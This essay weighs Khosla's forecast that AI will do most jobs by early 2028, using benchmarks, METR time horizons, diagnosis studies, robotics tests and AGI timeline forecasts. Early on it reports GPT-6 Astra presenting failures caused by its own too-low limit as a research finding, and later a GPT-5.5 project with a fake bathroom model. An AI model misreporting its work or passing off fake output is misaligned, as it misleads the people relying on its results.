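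The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. When asked to run a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. The false finding was a worse mistake than the low limit, because a reader might have believed it.

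The 65 percent is close to the 64 percent of all work that Khosla's "80 percent of 80 percent" requires, but the two figures measure different things. Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65 percent of the requirements does not mean being 65 percent of the way to automation in time or difficulty, since the AI may have met the easy ones. For example, it could suggest a promising line of research but struggled to turn it into an experiment someone could run.

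*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested another group of six models in November, including the two in its title. None met the standard for employees.

These results somewhat understate how well AI can do Epoch's work, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually gets right the first time and that Epoch now partly automates. A test that drops each task once AI can do it will keep finding that AI can't do the remaining tasks. Still, making one chart is a small part of anyone's week, and Epoch's staff know AI well and had good reason to want it to succeed.

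### How long a task AI can finish

A different way to measure progress is by the length of the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks, and uses their times as a measure of difficulty. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. The model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the calculation works. It amounts to fitting this curve to the results:

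p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the horizon (the task length at which p is 50 percent), and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Few employers would be happy with a 50 percent success rate, so METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which is shorter. If b were 1, the 80 percent horizon would be a quarter of h, so a model with an eight-hour 50 percent horizon would be 80 percent reliable only on tasks of up to two hours.

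One of the eight-hour tasks, described by the newsletter Understanding AI, involves writing special code for graphics chips to use in trading software. GPT-2, from 2019, could manage only tasks that take a person about two seconds. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours, or two full working days, were unreliable with the tasks it had. The best models had about reached the limit of what METR could reliably measure.

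The horizon doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and more recently about every four months. From 16 hours in May 2026, it would reach about three working weeks by February 2028 if it doubled every seven months, or nearly four months of work if it doubled every four.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that measuring these abilities is getting harder. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remained exponential on some abilities, but the models were weaker at work that called for judgment. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. METR (2026) found a similar contrast when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2,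 a sister model of Fable 5.2 for approved users. It considered Mythos 5.2 well ahead of Fable 5.1 on work that a computer can check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

The size of the horizon is also uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated it for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the times recorded for people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor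 of 2.3. A measured horizon of 16 hours could then be anywhere from seven to 37 hours.

A larger problem is that METR's tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a definite right answer. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with internal OpenAI and Google figures for research work that staff had given to AI. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a model with an extrapolated horizon of 33 hours could handle real research tasks of about one hour. The ratio may be smaller for ordinary offices, because the companies do unusually difficult work, but the trend in METR's results is clearly a poor guide to what AI can do in a job.

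### Diagnosing patients

Khosla's favorite example is medicine, where he has predicted since 2012 that doctors will be replaced. The strongest recent evidence for his view is a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, runs several AI agents as a panel of specialists that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the possible diagnoses. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it diagnosed 83 percent correctly, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians with reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on more typical emergency cases the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent. The system also cost a third to half as much as the doctors, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026).

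The emergency result is more useful for judging Khosla's forecast. Generalists would normally refer the very hard cases to specialists, whom the study didn't test, so the 36 percent partly reflects how poorly family doctors do outside their own field. Emergency cases are much closer to ordinary practice, and the AI still led by 33 points on those.

The hard-case score has hardly changed since an earlier version of the system. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that the earlier version scored up to 85 percent, more than four times the physicians' score, implying that they scored about 20 percent. Those physicians worked without textbooks or colleagues. Access to reference materials may be one reason the doctors in the later study did better, and it makes the comparison fairer. ITHome reports that much of the system's ability came from the underlying model,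 with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best, and that Microsoft's arrangement of agents added to it. If so, diagnosis should improve whenever general models do.

All the patients in these tests were simulated. A real patient may forget when the pain began or be too embarrassed to mention an important symptom. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish how real patients would fare, and that Microsoft plans a study in a hospital.

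Diagnosis is also only part of a doctor's job, which includes examining patients, agreeing on treatment, following up and keeping records. If diagnosis takes a quarter of a physician's hours, an AI that diagnosed perfectly would do 25 percent of the job, and would have to do most of the rest to reach 80 percent. AI can already help with records and perhaps with some follow-up, but this study didn't test either.

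### From tasks to whole jobs

AI can score very well on separate tasks and still be unreliable at a whole job. Closing a company's monthly accounts, for example, might involve ten linked tasks, where an early wrong entry spoils everything after it. If AI does each task correctly 95 percent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right 0.95^10 of the time, or about 60 percent. To get the whole job right 95 percent of the time, it would need to be about 99.5 percent reliable on each task.

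The 60 percent figure is only an illustration, because it assumes that mistakes are independent, and they seldom are. The accounts could be correct in 95 percent of months if the AI made all its mistakes in the same few difficult ones, but in only half of months if it never made two mistakes in the same month.

The freelance projects are some evidence against this pessimistic arithmetic. If each extra hour of work carried its own risk of failure, AI would do worse on long projects than on short ones. But the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. The type of work mattered more. The models couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but in minutes they could finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Success does fall with length in METR's software tasks, so accumulated mistakes are probably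 a bigger obstacle in some occupations than in others.

Optimists also point out that agents, like people, can check and correct their work. If the AI in the accounting example fixed four out of five of its mistakes, each task would be 99 percent reliable, and all ten would be right about 90 percent of the time. The Center for AI Safety got better results with a version of this, in which a second agent reviews each project like a demanding client and the first agent revises it until the reviewer is satisfied or the money runs out.

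But checking works only if the checker can recognize a mistake. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators, and adjusted it until its overall pass rate matched theirs on older models. The judge passed 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, or 17.9 percent. The human evaluators had passed 15, so they had rejected at least 28 of the 43 that the judge approved, or about two-thirds. The judge would have needed to open the 3D file and inspect it to catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom, and AI was still bad at that.

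Repeated attempts have a similar limit. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again could help only with the mixed group. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models surely fail on fewer tasks. But GPT-6 Astra's mistaken finding at Epoch suggests that models still had trouble recognizing their own errors in October 2026.

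Most jobs also involve other people, which these tests largely leave out. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) said that its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. None of the tasks involved back-and-forth with a person. Someone who has been in a job for years also knows things that aren't in any brief, such as which supplier always delivers late. METR compares an AI with an eight-hour horizon to a new hire or outside contractor given eight hours, and gives this as one reason such a horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs.

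### How close this is to 80 percent

How much of this work AI can do depends heavily on which version of Khosla's test one uses. For short desk tasks with clear instructions, AI may already be able to do 80 percent at a professional standard. GDPval supports this, as does the emergency-room result if a diagnosis counts as a task. On complete freelance projects, the best model is about halfway to that level. For whole jobs, there is little evidence that AI is near 80 percent. The tests barely measure whole jobs, and the best models failed when Epoch applied its own standard for employees.

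AI is improving fast enough that early 2028 shouldn't be dismissed. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose by nearly 39 points in 13 months, and the same gain over the next 13 months would take it to 80 percent in December 2027, just before the forecast's deadline. This projection is rough, since about half the gain came from one model and the remaining projects may be harder. Still, the version of Khosla's forecast that is easiest to meet, 80 percent of the work in 80 percent of jobs, could plausibly come true by then for jobs done entirely at a computer. AI seems unlikely to do 80 percent of those jobs in full by that date, because that would also require dependable checking, long memory and cooperation with colleagues.

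The tests also miss most occupations. GDPval and the extra tasks in *Joules-to-GDP* cover 80 of the roughly one thousand occupations in O*NET, the US government's database of jobs. Some of the 80 employ a great many people, so they account for a larger share of workers than of occupations, but they were not chosen to represent the whole economy. Even in these occupations, the tests include only work that produces a document or other file. A benchmark could include preparing a school principal's budget, but not calming a furious parent or much of the daily work of teachers, social workers, nurses and managers. Nor do the tests measure whether an AI could keep a psychiatric patient in treatment for a year or win back a customer who has decided to leave.

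## How much physical work robots can do

Almost everything in those benchmarks happens on a screen, but Khosla's 80 percent also covers people who cook, build and clean. In February he told Mattoo that robots lagged five years behind intellectual work and would take five years to mature. He said they would do jobs such as washing dishes and working on assembly lines and farms.

Five years from the interview is early 2031. If AI masters intellectual work in early 2028 and robots follow five years later, they arrive in early 2033. Both dates are too late for a forecast that ends in February 2028, so on Khosla's own assumptions AI would have to reach 80 percent without robots. His usual date of about 2030 fits his robot timeline much better, since it is only a year or so before the earlier of those dates.

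### How many jobs are mainly physical

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 151.9 million jobs in its May 2023 survey of employers. In seven of the survey's occupational groups, most people work with their hands or drive.

| Occupational group | Jobs (millions) | Share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation and moving materials | 13.8 | 9.1% |
| Preparing and serving food | 13.2 | 8.7% |
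| Production | 8.8 | 5.8% |
| Construction and extraction | 6.2 | 4.1% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 6.0 | 3.9% |
| Cleaning and groundskeeping | 4.4 | 2.9% |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 0.4 | 0.3% |
| Total | 52.8 | 34.8% |

About 35 of every 100 American jobs are mainly physical. Even if software could do all the other 65, robots would have to do 15 of the physical jobs, or 43 percent of them, to reach Khosla's 80.

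The count of physical jobs is debatable, but not by enough to make the forecast correct. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in some cities, so one could exclude transportation, but even without that whole group, which includes warehouse workers, the share is 26 percent. Adding the 7.1 million nursing assistants, home health aides and other healthcare support workers to the full count would raise the share to 39 percent. The survey also leaves out the self-employed and most farm workers. Physical jobs pay less than average, but at the survey's average wages they still account for roughly a quarter of all pay.

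The share is much higher outside rich countries. India's official labor force survey for 2023–24 found that 46 percent of workers were in agriculture, so software alone could do at most 54 percent of Indian jobs, and fewer once builders, cooks and drivers are excluded. Worldwide, about a quarter of workers farm, according to the International Labour Organization.

Khosla's looser test, 80 percent of the work in 80 percent of jobs, is not much easier to meet. AI would still have to do 80 percent of the work in at least 15 of the 35 physical jobs. Software can handle a roofer's quotes and invoices, but those make up far less than 80 percent of the work.

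The forecast is more likely to come true if the test counts only total work, with a threshold of 64 percent. Suppose software could do 95 percent of the work in the 65 other jobs and 10 percent of the work in the 35 physical ones. The total would be 61.75 + 3.5, or about 65 percent, just above the threshold. But the 65 include nurses, teachers and shop assistants, so 95 percent is very generous. At 80 percent, the total falls to 55.5. A two-year date is therefore compatible with a five-year lag for robots only if one counts total work and assumes that software can do nearly all the work in the other 65 jobs.

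### What robots can do now

Robots have improved a great deal in 2026, and the best evidence from a real workplace comes from Mercedes-Benz. In November, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a "vision-language-action" model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) called it the company's most capable model of this kind. DeepMind and the robot maker Apptronik tried it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, where Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo 2, picked loose metal brackets out of a bin and put them into the right containers. Another AI model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026) reports that the robots succeeded 96 percent of the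 time and describes the project as a proof of concept.

Sorting parts is real factory work, and Apptronik's chief executive said the model needed only a few weeks of extra training and lost little performance when it moved to the real line. But as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line was running. Those numbers matter because if the 96 percent success rate applies to each bracket and a robot picks one a minute, it fails about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, and somebody has to notice and correct each mistake.

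The same model's laboratory results vary widely from task to task. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), an article on another Chinese site, 智东西, reports that the model picked up pastries with tongs on every attempt, closed a toolbox lid on 93 percent of attempts, swept rubbish into a dustpan on 52 percent and folded trousers on 40 percent. These are big gains, since the previous model scored zero on the last three tasks, but a 40 percent success rate at folding trousers is too low for a hotel laundry.

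Somewhat surprisingly, general-purpose language models can now control robots too, usually by writing code that moves them. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and after five tries the model produced a very good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this more systematically, in simulation. Each model controlled a virtual Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with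 43.

Most of Astra's 61 successes came from the easier tasks. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and every model could walk the robot to a goal. Those four tasks gave Astra 40 successes. The other 21 came from 60 attempts at the remaining six tasks, which included carrying a box to a shelf and watering plants. Khosla's first example of robot labor was cleaning the dishes. Over 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, all the models together got five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

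Real robots have done better at some household chores. XDOF, a robotics company, tests models on 16 tasks using a two-armed robot and repeats each task 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2 percent in November, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt. No model had spread out the T-shirt in 143 earlier attempts.

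### From a demonstration to a job

A robot that succeeds in a demonstration may have practiced exactly that task. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviewed the designer of a set of chores, including using a key and spreading peanut butter, that robots mastered within months. He said he had "wildly underestimated" what they could do with cameras and simple grippers. But he explained that a person first guides the robot through each task hundreds of times, and then a model learns from the recordings. This training is practical for a factory robot that handles the same bracket all year, but much less so for a household robot that works in six different kitchens a week.

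General-purpose models need less training for each task, and they may eventually solve this problem. In October they still lacked some common sense about objects. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it badly until someone told it to use the handles. Noisy or partly blocked camera images also lowered every model's score, which is a concern for using robots in steamy kitchens or dusty barns.

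Hands are another weakness. Google DeepMind's July model, Gemini Robotics 2, was its first that could control an entire humanoid (Google DeepMind, 2026). Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the model unscrewed a light bulb on 92 percent of attempts but screwed one in on only 36 percent. Screwing a bulb in requires lining up the thread and feeling when it catches. Electricians make many such movements every day, often on a ladder.

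Robots are also slow. On one set of real-robot tests, the best language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks and needed about 30 minutes for each completed task, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, attributes part of the delay to the model thinking between commands and to the internet connection. It also warns that controlling a robot with a language model may be less reliable than older methods, especially where mistakes could hurt somebody. Google has added a system that steers the robot away from hazards as it moves. 智东西 reports that this system raised the rate of safely completed tasks near people by 43 percent, but doesn't give the rate itself.

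Speed and reliability could improve quickly, however. Playground, which evaluates robots, measures progress by the odds that the best system outscores an older one. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, and since September they have doubled about every five weeks. If the faster pace lasts another year, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks in about three minutes each, compared with a quarter of them at the slower pace. The faster trend rests on less than three months of data and mostly on two models released eight days apart, so the slower projection deserves at least as much weight. But if the faster trend holds, robots will be good at many separate physical tasks before February 2028, and Khosla's five-year lag will have been too long.

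Even then, robots probably could not do 43 percent of physical jobs in their entirety. A line cook also checks whether the fish is fresh, clears a blocked drain and works around four other people in a narrow space. A robot would need to do nearly all of that reliably for hours at a time, and no published test comes close to measuring whether one can.

### Two or three dollars an hour

The computing alone for the language models that now lead Playground's ranking costs far more than the two or three dollars an hour that Khosla expects to pay for robotic labor. Playground puts the computing cost at about $115 for each of the hardest tasks completed. At 30 minutes a task, that is $230 an hour, roughly 75 to 115 times Khosla's figure.

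On the fast projection, the cost falls to $12 a task, entirely because the robot fails less often. The task then takes three minutes, so an hour of robot work still costs $240. A person earning $20 an hour costs $1 for three minutes. Computing will probably become cheaper, which the projection leaves out, and smaller models built for robots should cost much less to run.

Khosla's figure is more believable if it covers only the machine. Suppose a robot costs $30,000, lasts three years and works 16 hours a day for 300 days a year. Over those 14,400 hours, it costs about $2.08 an hour before electricity, repairs and computing. With a single eight-hour shift on 250 days a year, the cost rises to $5 an hour. A robot that works at half a person's speed costs twice as much for the same work. A supervisor earning $20 an hour and watching ten robots adds $2 an hour per robot. So two or three dollars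 an hour is possible for a cheap, durable robot that works as fast as a person, day and evening, with hardly anyone watching. Those conditions might exist in a warehouse, but not on a farm that needs pickers for only six weeks a year.

### A billion robots

A shortage of robots in 2028 would limit how many people they could replace, but it wouldn't refute Khosla's forecast, since one working robot could show that robots can do physical work.

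The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. If output doubled every year, the total built would reach 91,000 by the end of 2027. If it grew tenfold every year, the total would be about 1.4 million, still less than 3 percent of the 52.8 million physical jobs in the United States alone. Robots that don't look like people can also do physical work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots operating in factories in 2024, but reaching that number took more than 60 years, and most of the robots repeat a few movements in a fixed place.

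Khosla's long-range robot numbers are very large, and their dates vary. In 2024, he forecast a million two-legged robots by 2034. A year later, he imagined them outnumbering cars, of which there are well over a billion, within a decade, according to New India Abroad's *Computers will learn 'humans'*. TeamDay's *Bipedal Robots Will Be Bigger Than the Auto Industry*, a third party's summary of his views, says a billion by 2040 is "the underestimate". Khosla himself wrote about a billion "bipedal (and other) robots" in January 2026 as part of a vision of 2050, Business Today's *Fewer cars, faster flights, AI everywhere* (2026) reported. The 2050 date has better support, and that figure also includes robots that aren't humanoid.

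Reaching a billion robots by 2040 would require much faster growth in production than reaching a billion by 2050. If output doubled every year from 13,000 robots in 2025, the total would reach about 850 million by the end of 2040. Manufacturers would have to make 426 million robots in that last year, more than four times the number of cars and trucks the world now makes annually. Growth of about 50 percent a year would be enough to reach a billion by 2050, if none of the robots wore out.

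## When other forecasters expect comparable AI

Few other forecasters include robots in their definition of AGI. Most predict when AI will match or beat people at mental work, and many set a standard of skill far above what an ordinary job requires. Their dates range from 2027 to 2050. Much of that spread comes from people forecasting different things, so a date is hard to interpret without knowing which milestone it refers to.

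### Forecasts from the same month

Altman's remark at the Delhi summit is the closest to Khosla's in time. Early superintelligence within "a couple of years" would arrive at about Khosla's date, but it means much more than doing four-fifths of jobs adequately. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East also quotes Altman as saying that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centers than outside them. That prediction is about quantity, and capacity can grow without AI becoming able to do new kinds of jobs, as it would if someone ran a hundred million copies of a bookkeeping program.

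Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at the summit that the world was nearing AI systems that surpass most people at most tasks. He gave no date in the remarks the magazine quotes. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said AGI might arrive "within the next five years", or by early 2031. That is three years after the date attributed to Khosla and close to the 2030 date he usually gives.

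In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence, all during 2027. A week before Khosla's keynote, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, the same advance would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029, though they expected growth in computing and staff to slow. Khosla's date of early 2028 falls within this range, which comes from a group known for expecting advanced AI soon.

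Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, were more cautious. As of February 2026, they gave AGI a 25 percent chance by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. To count as AGI under their definition, a system must pass a two-hour conversation test against judges trying to expose it as an AI, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and score highly on both an academic knowledge test and a set of programming problems. Assembling the car is demanding physical work, but none of the conditions involves holding a job. Even so, these forecasters would presumably have given AGI by February 2028 less than a one-in-four chance.

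### How AI could speed up its own development

The main argument for early dates is that AI will do more and more of the research that produces better AI. An AI company improves its models partly by buying more computing power and partly by finding better training methods. Researchers find those methods by thinking of ideas, writing code and running experiments. AI can already do some of this work quickly, so better methods arrive sooner and the next model is more capable. That model can then do a larger share of the research on its successor.

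Discoveries get harder as the easy ideas run out. If each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset that difficulty, progress keeps accelerating. Otherwise, the boost from AI levels off.

The best evidence that the process has begun comes from METR, which spent months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the public version of METR's report. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full report. Between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as in the previous 12 months. METR thought AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. But the published report omits METR's reasons for this conclusion and most of the evidence its investigators found most informative, so outsiders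 cannot fully check it.

Doubling the overall pace requires speeding up the researchers by more than a factor of two. Suppose half of a model's improvement normally comes from extra computing power in training and half from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If methods normally supply two-thirds of the improvement, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

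Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, which gives this formula:

m = √(L × C)

Here m is how many times faster methods improve, L is how many times faster researchers work, and C is how far computing power for experiments exceeds its usual trend. If C is 1, L must be between 4 and 9 for m to be between 2 and 3. Cotra raises the estimate of L to about 10 because several months of fast progress will already have used up some of the easier ideas. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times as fast.

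### The AI Futures Project's November update

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published new forecast dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated from METR's figures that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November had been below 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of the group's model.

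The update's authors forecast two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of them think this will probably happen in 2027. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They give it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

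They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive. A straight-line extension of the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing which experiments are worth running) gives July or September 2027. Extending a graph of how much of Anthropic's research AI can do gives late 2027, and extending the speedups that staff report gives mid-2028. None of these methods allows for AI further accelerating its own progress.

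The group's main model does allow for that. It simulates many possible futures, and for this update the group kept only those in which the speedup from AI had reached 1.7 by November 2026. In half of the remaining futures, the superhuman researcher arrives by February 2027. When the group also required the speedup to be only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

Most of these methods depend on evidence from one company, and some on what its employees say about their own productivity, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The filtering is also awkward because, when a model gave an event less than a 4 percent chance and it happened, the few simulated futures that included it may be right for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion. They warned that the rushed update might contain errors, though they thought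 these were very unlikely to change the overall result.

The group had already replaced one weak method that year. Its original model relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need before a company could do without its programmers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, switched to tracking how much AI speeds up programming. They assumed that the gain above normal speed keeps doubling. A programmer who works at 1.5 times normal speed today would work at twice normal speed after one doubling, three times after two and five times after three.

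Top-expert-dominating AI might not pass Khosla's test, because without robots it could not do 80 percent of jobs. It would probably pass the loosest version, which counts only total work. But a system could also pass Khosla's test by doing most jobs as well as an average employee, which should be possible before AI beats the best experts. If the group's 35 to 65 percent is right, the chance of AI that can do most desk work competently by early 2028 should therefore be somewhat higher.

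The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was a little more skeptical than the AI Futures Project in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under". Mowshowitz also worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

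### The fall in pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI published figures that seemed to show an even sharper acceleration. They concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right fragment a 50 percent chance would have a loss of 0.69; at 60 percent, the loss would be 0.51.

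*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes METR's plot of pretraining loss for 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. A model that gave the correct next fragment of code a 50 percent chance would give it about 51 percent after a year at the old rate, or about 58 percent after a year at the new one.

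This is a large change, and it is harder to explain away than a benchmark score because OpenAI used the same test throughout. But the new trend covers less than a year and may have an ordinary cause. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and solved the problem around March 2026. It could then apply two years of accumulated research at once, with computing power it already had. If so, part of the drop comes from OpenAI catching up, and the loss should soon fall more slowly again.

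Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show how much that stage can matter. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. A rapid fall in loss is therefore good evidence that models are improving, but it can't be converted into a number of jobs.

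### Objections to the short dates

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first accepted METR's findings but later had doubts, including one about computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power, and METR did not rule out that Anthropic had done so. If it had, AI's own contribution would be smaller. Cotra's formula multiplies L by C, so if computing power for experiments were at twice its usual trend, the speedup in labor needed to explain the result would fall by half, from between 4 and 9 to between 2 and 4.5. That would still be a big effect from AI, but well below 12.

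Tadepalli also doubts the staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. If output rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, 50 times as many people would do about seven times as much. So if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI, which sounds absurd. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40 percent of their colleagues to keep the newest AI. By the same reasoning, that implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

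The OpenAI figure is probably too low. Its researchers compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so their answer excludes GPT-5.2's own contribution. The true speedup is likely well above 1.3 and well below 12, a range that includes both a modest boost and a self-reinforcing process.

Anthropic's progress might also have sped up because the company got a benefit from reasoning training that OpenAI had gotten a year earlier. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page started in 2024, nostalgebraist noted that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody credited that acceleration to AIs doing research, because AI agents weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models began improving twice as fast in late 2025.

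If Anthropic was catching up with a training method, its progress in 2027 should continue steadily at the new speed, but if AI is driving the acceleration, progress should keep getting faster.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three measures when reasoning models arrived, but not on a fourth, which used machine-learning problems that gave a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of work. If that is right, fast progress on the tasks that companies train for may not carry over to other tasks.

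This matters a great deal for Khosla's forecast. AI research is done on computers, and experiments often give measurable results within hours or days. Feedback in many other jobs is much slower and vaguer. To train AI to manage a school, a company would need records of how principals handled angry parents and failing teachers, and it might take a year to learn whether a decision had worked. According to Tadepalli, people who expect AGI to take decades often argue that collecting such data will hold AI back even after it has automated AI research. METR's study doesn't address that argument because it covered only AI research.

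The usual answer, which may well be true, is that much better AI would need much less data, just as a capable new employee doesn't need 10,000 examples of a task. But AI would first have to gain this ability and then learn the jobs, and Khosla's date leaves only 14 months for both.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed these questions on a podcast in late November. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo thinks AI is more than 50 percent likely to be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at around 20 percent. Erdil himself gave a slightly lower estimate of 10 to 20 percent over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040.

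Erdil said that he and Kokotajlo differed mainly over the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could improve itself enormously with a fixed supply of chips and hardly any new data from the real world, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely. Kokotajlo expects AI to take over the whole research process, slightly more likely than not in 2027, and then to quickly overcome its present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person to learn something new.

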